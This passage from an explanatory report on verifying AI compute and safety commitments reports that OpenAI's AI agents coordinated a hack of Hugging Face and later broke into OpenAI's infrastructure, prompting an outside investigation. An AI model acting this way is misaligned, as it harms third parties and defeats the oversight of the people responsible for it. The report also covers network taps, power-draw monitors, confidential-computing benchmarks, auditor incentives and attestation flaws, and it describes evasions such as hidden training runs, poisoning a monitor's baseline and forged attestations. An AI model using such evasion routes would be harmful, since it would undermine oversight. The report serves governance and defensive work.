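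A limit on total computing is much cheaper to check than a general claim of honest training, because exceeding the limit affects so much of the record. If a company trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a company that used twice the declared data, and 49 checks do the same for 10% extra. Extra training steps would show up in the taps as messages with no entry in the record, so the taps would probably expose the secret week of training described above. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000–25,000. Checking 500 to 1,000 complete steps would cost $7–14 million.

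No one has yet built this system. The design covers only the main training phase of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, although both are increasingly important at the frontier. It also leaves out training spread over several data centres, and the taps can't capture traffic between GPUs inside one server. The riskiest gap is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the weights, for a full language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. If that is infeasible, the protocol will need a redesign. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

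### Monitoring a whole data centre

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers a harder case, in which two rival states want to check each other's data centres and neither trusts the other's chips. Cankaya puts the taps on the link between the AI servers and the outside world because it carries less traffic than the links used for training, and its prompts and answers are easier to interpret than raw numbers.

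The taps send the verifier only hashes, while the data centre's operator keeps the data. At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random, and the operator must then enter the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside its own facility. Computers belonging to each side reconstruct the request, run the model again and check whether the use was allowed. Nothing leaves the room unless both sides' computers agree, and if the sample passes, the verifier learns almost nothing beyond that result.

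To prevent leaks, the operator receives a copy of every signal the verifier's devices send out and can confirm that each signal contains only the correct hashes. Optical splitters make the copies. They are little more than fused strands of glass, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope. Advanced chips are much harder to trust, because researchers have hidden sabotage in them that even an electron microscope could barely detect.

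Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets, and the draft gives no measurements to support them. The system would also need guards, cameras and random inspections.

Cankaya disagrees with Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues about how much a verifier needs to know. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the most immediate use of verification is to enforce a limit on total computing. Cankaya would record enough to identify every run of a model, arguing that total computing reveals little about compliance with most of the rules that states might want. Enforcing a limit on total computing does not require that much detail, but enforcing a ban on using approved models for fraud or weapons work probably does.

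Any such system will also raise false alarms. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a frontier training run, and a single error looks the same as deliberate tampering. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, cheaters can use the same excuse, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya recommends that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but does not specify the details.

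Prototypes were at an early stage in late 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects but gives no results from either. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, who publish their findings even when a method fails.

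David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on 1 December in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check, until the tools allowed them to reopen. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in the simpler goal of confirming that chips only run approved models and do no training. That would suit a full pause, while checking that training stays within limits is harder but would let some of it continue. Lui warns against relying only on the simpler goal.

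### Computing that nobody declared

A company that uses a tenth of its chips for a secret training run and keeps honest records for the rest will pass whether inspectors check a sample of 300 records or 300,000.

If the verifier knows where the chips are, physical measurements can help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor outside the chip to record the electric current a GPU drew over 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted activity, meaning idling and answering requests, and had it flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise it. In one of these, the GPU alternated between training and answering requests. The monitor detected all 188 such episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

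The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate per GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any sign of trouble. The verifier would need an independent way to know what the GPU was doing during the recording.

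Neither current sensors nor network taps can reveal chips at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Finding those chips depends on the kind of chip counting Harack and colleagues describe, and on intelligence services and whistleblowers, which Amodo expects to remain part of any verification scheme.

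## Benchmarks of confidential computing

Confidential computing has much lower overhead than zero-knowledge proofs because the verifier relies on the hardware's signed statement instead of a proof of the calculation. It reduced a server's output by 1–3% in the best-configured tests, but by 30–40% with unsuitable software.

### How a processor and a GPU protect a model together

Cloud companies usually divide each computer into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. Intel and AMD sell CPUs that can do this. A GPU cannot provide a trusted execution environment (TEE) on its own, so it has to work with a confidential virtual machine.

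NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in all the benchmarks below, has published only an outline of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by intercepting the traffic between the driver software and an H100 GPU. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The GPU starts up and runs only firmware (its built-in software) that carries NVIDIA's signature. It also closes off most of the routes by which the operator could read its memory or change its settings.
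2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys for encrypting the data and commands that pass between them.
3. The GPU sends a report with 64 records, each holding a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration. It signs the report with a key that depends on a secret NVIDIA fused into that chip. The CPU signs a similar report on the software in the virtual machine.
4. A verifier checks both signatures and compares the hashes with the expected values.
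5. If everything matches, the virtual machine can receive secrets such as the key that decrypts the model's weights, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
6. The CPU encrypts each prompt and puts it in a shared part of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there, decrypts it and calculates with ordinary, unencrypted numbers. The answer returns by the same route.

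Step 5 protects an AI company that rents computers from a cloud provider, because a machine that fails the check never receives the weights. It does not bind the AI company, which has other copies of the weights. Customers who want to know which model they are using therefore have to check the signed reports themselves, then send their prompts through an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested virtual machine.

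### The Blackwell benchmark

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor. They used one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and ran each test twice on the same GPUs and disks, once with confidential mode on and once with it off.

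| Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software, 72 billion parameters | Throughput down by under 1% in most tests |
| Inference on four GPUs, adapted software, 229 billion parameters | Throughput down 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | Throughput down about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, stock software, 8 billion parameters | Throughput down 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, two models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | Each step 11–13% longer |
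| Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers | Each step 24% longer |

A company that loses 3% of its throughput needs about 3% more GPUs to serve the same customers, and one that loses 35% needs 54% more. Asad and Grunseid summarise the performance overhead for training as 10–13%, but that range leaves out the 8-bit result.

Measurement errors can easily be larger than the effect being measured. An early run by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% loss on a task where the true loss is about 2%, because a previous test had left the GPU in an abnormal state. They then restarted the machine between tests.

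### Two sources of delay

GPUs calculate at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Delays arise when the CPU sends commands to a GPU and when GPUs exchange data with each other.

To produce one token, the CPU may have to send a GPU hundreds of commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. Confidential mode raised the time for each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, regardless of how much work the command started. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates a language model answering eight requests at once, with about 181 commands per step.

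| How the CPU sends the commands | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41× |
| As one recorded sequence | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04× |

In the second case, the program records the sequence once, and the CPU replays it with a single command. The GPU does the same arithmetic in both cases, so nearly all of the slowdown in the first case comes from sending commands.

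Asad and Grunseid suggest estimating the delay as 12 microseconds per command. For the first row, that gives 181 × 12 = 2,172 extra microseconds, about 58% of the measured 3,714. They call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured 31 when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode. The rule was more accurate for a real model of 9 billion parameters running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM split the sequence into pieces and sent about 185 commands per step, for which the rule predicts 2,220 extra microseconds. The measured figure was 2,280.

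Because the overhead per command is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the total when each command starts more work. Larger models and more simultaneous requests both increase the work per command.

Most of the slowdown in stock software has a related cause. Normally the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending back the token it just produced. In confidential mode the CPU has to wait for that small transfer to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. In one test, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and throughput fell by 39%. A software change that moves the waiting to a separate worker removes nearly all of this loss on a single GPU.

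The other delay affects large models, which companies split over several GPUs that exchange partial results at every layer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption slowed data copying between GPUs by 11–18%, so the delay grows with the number of bytes copied. Serving the 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss from encryption and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

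The loss was also smaller for longer answers, because reading a prompt causes a burst of traffic between GPUs, while writing an answer causes only a little at a time. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain part of this overhead differently. They work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs. They found that with confidential computing on, each small exchange between GPUs took 10–15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9–13 microseconds longer on Hopper, the previous generation, which does not encrypt these links. They conclude that much of the overhead is a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's firmware. If so, faster encryption would not remove it.

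### Why the studies disagree

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that requests to a Hopper GPU on Google's cloud took roughly 21–30% longer with confidential computing enabled. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) had found a throughput loss of 4–8% on a similar GPU.

| Study | GPUs | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
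|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1–8 B200 (Blackwell) | Inference, well configured | Throughput down 1–3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 (Blackwell) | Inference, 397 billion parameters | Throughput down 1–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 (Hopper) | Inference | Each token 1–118% slower |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 or 8 H200 | Fine-tuning | Throughput down 18–32% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 (Hopper) | Inference, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Delay up 21–30%, throughput down 15–17.5% |
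| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 (Hopper) | Inference, 7 billion parameters | Throughput down 4–8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If every token takes twice as long, delay rises by 100% and throughput falls by 50%. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculated by dividing the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. As a share of normal throughput, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%.

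The load on the server can distort a comparison even more. When Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests in progress on the larger model, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server had reached its capacity. At 40 requests, when both servers were close to their limits, the gap was under 10%.

Configuration accounts for much of the rest. In Verma and Drean's worst case, a single user ran a large model split over eight GPUs, using a version of vLLM not adapted to confidential mode, and each token took 118% longer. With 32 simultaneous requests and longer prompts, the increase was 49%. On software that NVIDIA had adapted, the smallest increase was about 1%.

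Nobody has yet explained all the differences between the results. Chrapek and colleagues used vLLM without special changes and a model about the same size as the smaller one in Wang and colleagues' study, but lost at most half as much throughput. The two teams' servers had CPUs from different makers. Wang and colleagues do not name their serving software and did not record how the GPU spent its time, so it is hard to tell which difference in setup mattered.

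The training results also differ by a factor of about two. Asad and Grunseid's 11–13% longer steps amount to 10–12% less throughput, while Verma and Drean lost 18–21% when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. They lost about 30% when they trained only a small add-on, which takes less calculation per step. The two teams used different models and software. Verma and Drean also found that overhead roughly doubled when they went from one Blackwell GPU to several, which puzzled them because Hopper GPUs showed no such jump. They think only NVIDIA can explain the jump, because the firmware is closed.

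Several of these teams have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 throughput results it published average about 96%. Tinfoil also sells confidential computing, which makes its less favorable results more persuasive.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step that adds no delay to later requests. Loading a model takes longer with confidential computing, because data enters each GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second instead of about 50. For 100 gigabytes of weights, that means about 10 seconds instead of two, which hardly matters on a server that runs for weeks. The 1–3% figure also excludes the work of producing the signed statement that accompanies each answer in the design by Schnabl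 and colleagues, though that work is probably small.

A more serious omission is traffic between machines. Confidential mode stops a GPU from sending data directly to another machine, so the data has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a speed of 3 gigabytes a second for confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs across many machines, so the 10–13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured inside one server is a poor guide to the overhead of such a run. The low figures support promises about which model a company serves and how that model scored on a test, but not yet promises about how the company trained it.

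New hardware may narrow this gap. Chip makers are introducing a standard that lets a CPU and a GPU exchange encrypted data without a bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect it to restore direct traffic between machines as well, but they could not test it on their server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but none of the benchmarks above covers Rubin.

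### What the verifier has to trust

Attested hardware can provide evidence with every answer while adding a few per cent of overhead. A zero-knowledge proof would add far more overhead but provide stronger evidence.

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip maker's keys. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone able to certify such keys could produce valid reports about any software, even without the chip. Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the design. Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data travels between the CPU and the GPU. They found weaknesses in how some of these routes are protected and reported them to NVIDIA, but could not assess one route because its software is closed-source.

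The makers of confidential computing hardware do not promise that it will resist every attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips, among the threats that NVIDIA's design covers, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a way to interfere with confidential virtual machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and to forge attestations on Intel's. The attack required physical access to the computer, but not expensive equipment.

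Physical access is a bigger problem for safety commitments than for the usual uses of confidential computing, which aim to protect customers from a cloud provider's staff or from other tenants. The AI company is the party that might cheat on a safety commitment, and it may own the data centre.

Even a genuine attestation can give false assurance. It identifies the software, but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer could verify a genuine server and still send data to a different one. Gloria Z adds that the signed measurement describes the software at launch. If it leaves out a setting that affects the model's behaviour, the operator can change that setting without changing the attestation.

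### Does this matter equally for a customer, a regulator and a rival state?

A customer mainly wants to know that the provider is not saving money by running a cheaper model. To cheat, the provider would have to tamper with its servers, including any it added later, and rely on its staff to keep quiet. If it rented the servers, it would also need the cloud company's help. The equipment for tampering may be cheap, but customers would probably punish forged evidence much more severely than an undisclosed change of model. Attested hardware therefore seems strong enough for this purpose, at least where the maker has fixed the known flaws.

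A company may have more to gain from cheating a regulator than from cheating a customer, for example if it wants to release a model that failed a safety test. But a regulator can have powers that customers lack. It could inspect the servers, insist on up-to-date firmware, or require the company to run the test in a data centre that someone else controls. It could also ask for both attestation, which would add 3% to the company's computing, and zero-knowledge proofs for one answer in a thousand, which would add about 4.5%, for a total of about 8%. The company would then have to defeat two unrelated protections to cheat on the answers covered by both.

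Attested hardware is much less convincing between rival states. A state can have intelligence services, unlimited physical access to its own data centres, and influence over chip makers based on its territory. Gloria Z therefore counts physical attacks, secret backdoors and vendor collusion among the threats a treaty would have to withstand, and thinks relying only on makers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

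A treaty would also have to account for computing that no attestation covers, because an operator can run a second virtual machine beside the attested one. Gloria Z gives the example of a site with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverted 1% of that capacity, it could in under four months reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The verifier would still need network taps, power measurements or inspections to detect the diversion. Gloria Z is hopeful that open chip designs and years of testing can fix most of the weaknesses, but thinks there is no settled solution to the problem of trusting the makers' keys.

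## What verification costs in money and time

For a company deciding whether to make a commitment provable, confidential computing is the easiest method to price, because cloud companies publish what they charge for it. In 2026 they charged between nothing and about 10% extra for one GPU.

### What clouds charge for confidential GPUs

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud both rent out NVIDIA H100 GPUs with and without confidential mode. These are hourly on-demand prices for machines with one GPU.

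| | Azure, East US 2 | Google Cloud, us-central1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | $6.98 (May 2026) | $10.92 (April 2026) |
| Confidential machine | $6.98 (April 2026) | About $12.02 (surcharge as of June 2026) |
| Premium | None | About 10% |

The Azure prices come from the price tracker CloudPrice, which lists the ordinary machine as *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* and the confidential one as *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*. Azure sells the confidential machine at its own price, so there is no separate charge for confidential mode. The two machines differ slightly, with the confidential one allowing 30,000 uncached disk operations a second and the ordinary one 100,000.

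Google does charge separately. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.98 an hour for the GPU, plus small amounts for processors and memory. The total for this machine is $1.10 an hour, on top of the ordinary price listed in Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price*, another tracker. Because the surcharge is flat, a customer who had negotiated the ordinary price down by half would pay a premium of about 20%, unless the surcharge fell too.

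The choice of cloud provider affects the bill more than the choice of confidential mode. Azure's confidential machine costs 42% less than Google's, and costs 13% more in the Central US region than in East US 2.

Customers ultimately pay for tokens, so lost speed matters as well as the hourly price. If confidential mode raises the hourly price by a share s and lowers throughput by a share l, the cost of a token rises by

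(1 + s)/(1 − l) − 1.

Chrapek and colleagues measured their 4–8% throughput loss on this same pair of Azure machines. Because the two machines have the same price, the loss makes each token about 4–9% more expensive. On Google's cloud, Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 15–17.5%, which together with the surcharge makes each token 29–33% more expensive. Better-configured software would probably reduce both figures.

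Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of confidential GPUs and confidential CPUs at Google's prices for spare capacity. When a model with 7 billion parameters handled few requests at once, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The CPU's advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests or with longer prompts. A small company with light traffic may therefore get attested answers most cheaply on a CPU.

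None of these prices applies to a large training run. In 2025, Google Cloud offered confidential H100s only as one-GPU machines in three zones (*From clicks to clusters*), and Microsoft lists only a one-GPU size for its confidential H100 series.

### What human investigators cost

Human audits usually need more expert time than computing, but a 2026 investigation had a large computing bill. In July, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

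*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three investigators used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. If all three were on site every day, that is about $22,000 in credits per person-day. Even at $5,000 a day each, their time on site would have cost only $90,000, though analysis and writing elsewhere would add to that. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price.

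That sum paid for a narrow inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, which concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problem. At the same rate, examining a full year of agents' activity would cost about $21 million in credits, although most weeks presumably contain less to investigate.

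The inquiry would still depend on AI even with a larger budget. Stan notes that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned relying on AI this way could weaken the investigation. If the model judged the agents too generously, the investigators could miss evidence they had no time to read themselves.

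### Does it matter if the audited company pays?

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. Let F be the future fees the auditor would lose by writing an unfavourable report, q the chance that a falsely favourable report comes to light, and R what the auditor would then lose. Honesty pays when

q × R > F.

If F is $5 million and q is 10%, the auditor must stand to lose more than $50 million. A large firm with many clients may meet this condition easily. A small specialist that gets most of its income from one AI company may not, even if it knows more about AI.

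Anthropic's arrangements show how hard it is for a company to avoid paying its own evaluators. In September 2026 it said it would pay Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed evaluators, though it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can probably meet that standard while taking a fee, because it has many other clients.

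METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry. Free credits give an investigator less reason for bias than a fee does, since the investigator can't spend them on salaries. But a company that supplies the credits can limit how much evidence an investigator examines, and it can refuse access next time, so F in the formula includes the value of future access as well as money.

California allows these payments but regulates them. Senate Bill 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the bill text in *SB 813* on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, the assessed company may pay "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The company must not control the organisation. The agency must also set up procedures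 for suspending or ending designations, which must take into account conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in audit reports.

The ban on result-based fees removes the crudest incentive to favour the company, but not the main one, which is that an auditor can lose next year's contract after an unfavourable report. Designated organisations must report changes in their funding sources each year, which should help outsiders notice when one depends heavily on a single client. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the company, so that F no longer depended on pleasing the company.

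The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits after that. OpenAI supported both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected them to add another set of rules while national and international standards were still developing.

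Even an independent auditor may be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic gave METR wide access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see.

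The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had the opposite weakness, because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers had seen much less, so there was probably less to redact. Deeper access gives an auditor more information, but it may not increase how much the public can check.

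### Checking a $100 million training run

The table applies the overheads from earlier sections to a hypothetical training run that costs $100 million and takes 100 days. Researchers measured or estimated those overheads for smaller or different workloads, so the results show only the rough scale of the costs.

| Method | Overhead | Added cost | Added time on the same chips | Where the overhead comes from |
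|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled checks | 2–10% | $2–10 million | 2–10 days | Estimates, plus a measurement on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Confidential computing | 10–13% | $10–13 million | 10–13 days | Measurements on one server with eight GPUs |
| Full proof at 1,000 times | 100,000% | $100 billion | About 270 years | Round figure based on small proofs |
| Full proof at 10,000 times | 1,000,000% | $1 trillion | About 2,700 years | Round figure based on small proofs |

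The multipliers for full proofs are very uncertain. Liao and colleagues' timings for fine-tuning imply a 137-fold slowdown, which would still raise a cost of $100 million to nearly $14 billion. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate of 500,000 times, far above the multipliers in both rows. A company could shorten the wait by using more chips, but finishing a proof with a multiplier of 1,000 in another 100 days would take 1,000 times as many chips as the training run used.

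Confidential computing could also cost more than the table shows, because the benchmark did not include traffic between servers. It is unclear whether a system of sampled checks can be built for a frontier model.

With the two cheaper methods, a company can avoid the delay by renting more chips. If each training step takes 10% longer, it can rent the same chips for 110 days or 10% more chips for 100 days. Both options cost about $110 million if training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, so a company would accept the delay only if it couldn't get more chips or connect them efficiently. AI companies are often short of chips and power, so the extra computing tends to delay training.

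### What is ten days worth?

A ten-day delay can be longer than the lead one leading company's public model has over another's. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). If Anthropic had released its model ten days later, it would not have had that lead. Release dates are only a rough measure of the gap between companies, since companies also have stronger unreleased models.

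The pace of progress gives another comparison. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Over a delay of d days, the frontier advances by a factor of about

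2^(d/110).

A company that finishes ten days late faces rivals whose models can handle tasks that are about 6.5% longer. For a 13-day delay, the difference is 8.5%. A company would notice this, but it is small compared with the gain from one generation of models to the next.

A human audit can take longer than that. METR published its report on the OpenAI incident on 26 August, 44 days after the week it covered. If a company had to hold back a model for 44 days, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow by about 32%. Auditors can avoid most of this delay by working while the company trains and tests the model, which is one practical argument for embedding them in the company.

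Delay hurts a company most when it is the only one that verifies. If all its rivals lose the same ten days to the same checks, their relative positions hardly change. Leads may also be longer between states than between companies. In Gan's example, the leading country is six months ahead, so a ten-day delay would use up about a twentieth of its lead.

### The sums against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $10 million in about 80 minutes and enough to cover METR's $400,000 token bill in about three minutes. The $100 billion for a full proof would take a year and a half of revenue, and $1 trillion would take nearly 15 years. The $1 trillion is also more than the roughly $895 billion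 Anthropic had committed to future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Anthropic could easily pay for sampled checks or confidential computing on a $100 million training run, but lost time would probably cost it more than the computing. The company takes in about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, releasing it ten days late would lose the company about $185 million, over 18 times the $10 million for computing.

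Verifying answers to customers may cost more than verifying training, because the overhead recurs. If, for illustration, serving customers took 40% of revenue, it would cost Anthropic $6.8 billion a quarter, and confidential computing with 3% overhead would add about $200 million. A company of this size could afford that, but it is more than a third of Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the same quarter. The company blamed that loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so needing more chips would raise a cost that is already a problem.

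### Who bears the cost, and whom it favours

A company can cover the cost of verification by raising prices, accepting lower profits or doing less research. If every competitor has the same cost, prices will probably rise and customers will pay much of the cost. If only one company pays for verification, it can raise its prices only by the amount customers think the evidence is worth, and has to absorb the rest.

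Confidential computing burdens large and small companies fairly evenly, since the overhead grows with use. A start-up can rent one confidential Azure machine for about $61,000 a year, the same price as an ordinary one. Large companies are better placed to configure the software well, and in the benchmarks configuration determined whether throughput fell by 1–3% or by over 30%.

Audits favour large companies because much of an audit's cost is fixed. Suppose two companies each pay $400,000 for an audit and 5% more for computing. Verification then adds 25% to a computing bill of $2 million a year, but only 5.02% to one of $2 billion. California's law is meant to limit this burden by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had done for similar requirements.

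Sampling also takes a smaller share of a company's computing as the company gives more answers, because the number of checks needed does not depend on the number of answers. If each proof takes 45 times as much computing as the answer, 300 proofs a month would add 4.5% to the computing of a company that gives 300,000 answers a month, but only 0.00045% for one that gives 3 billion. A rule that required proof of a fixed percentage of answers would make the larger company spend far more than necessary.

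The need for secrecy can make verification harder for a wealthy company than for a start-up. A start-up that serves an open-weight model can let a verifier see the weights, so it doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. A frontier company has much more to lose from exposure, and the redactions in METR's report suggest that this matters a lot to Anthropic, which could afford the audit many times over.

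### When would a customer or an insurer pay?

A customer should pay for proof when it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Google's surcharge on one machine is about $9,600 a year. If a tampered or substituted model would cost a customer $1 million, the surcharge is worth paying if the proof lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least about one percentage point. A bank or hospital might well reach that threshold, but someone using a chatbot to draft emails would not. Azure charges the same hourly price with or without proof, so the customer only has to accept a slightly slower machine.

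But only customers who rent a machine and run a model themselves have this choice. Customers of a closed model can't buy attested answers unless the vendor offers them.

An insurer would make a similar calculation. For a policy that covers a loss of $50 million, a $400,000 inquiry pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a claim by 0.8 percentage points. The insurer would first need to know that the fact being checked predicts claims. Proof that a company served the tested model is worth little if the test doesn't predict accidents. Insurers may therefore be more willing to pay for audits of a company's safeguards than for proofs of its computations.

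SB 813 gives them another reason to consider audits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. An audit could therefore strengthen a careful company's defence and reduce what its insurer expects to pay. A failed audit could help the plaintiff, which gives a careless company a reason not to commission one while audits remain voluntary.

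## Where verified computing is already used, and what it shows

Apple has run AI models for its customers on attested hardware since 2024. Its privacy promise is that nobody except the user can read a request, not even Apple's staff. Small pilot tests of a company's own closed model inside such hardware began only in 2026.

### Services that prove privacy

Apple's phones and computers handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to a data centre. The servers there have to decrypt a request to answer it, so encrypting it on the way doesn't stop the operator from reading it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tries to lock itself out:

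1. Apple puts fingerprints of all the software that runs on the servers in a public log, which it cannot change unnoticed. It also publishes the software, so that outside researchers can inspect it.
2. Before sending a request, the user's device compares the servers' attestations with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it.
3. A server answers the request and then deletes it. The software has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers can't look at the data even when they are repairing a fault.

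Apple also tries to make physical attacks harder. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who broke into one server could not route a particular person's requests to it.

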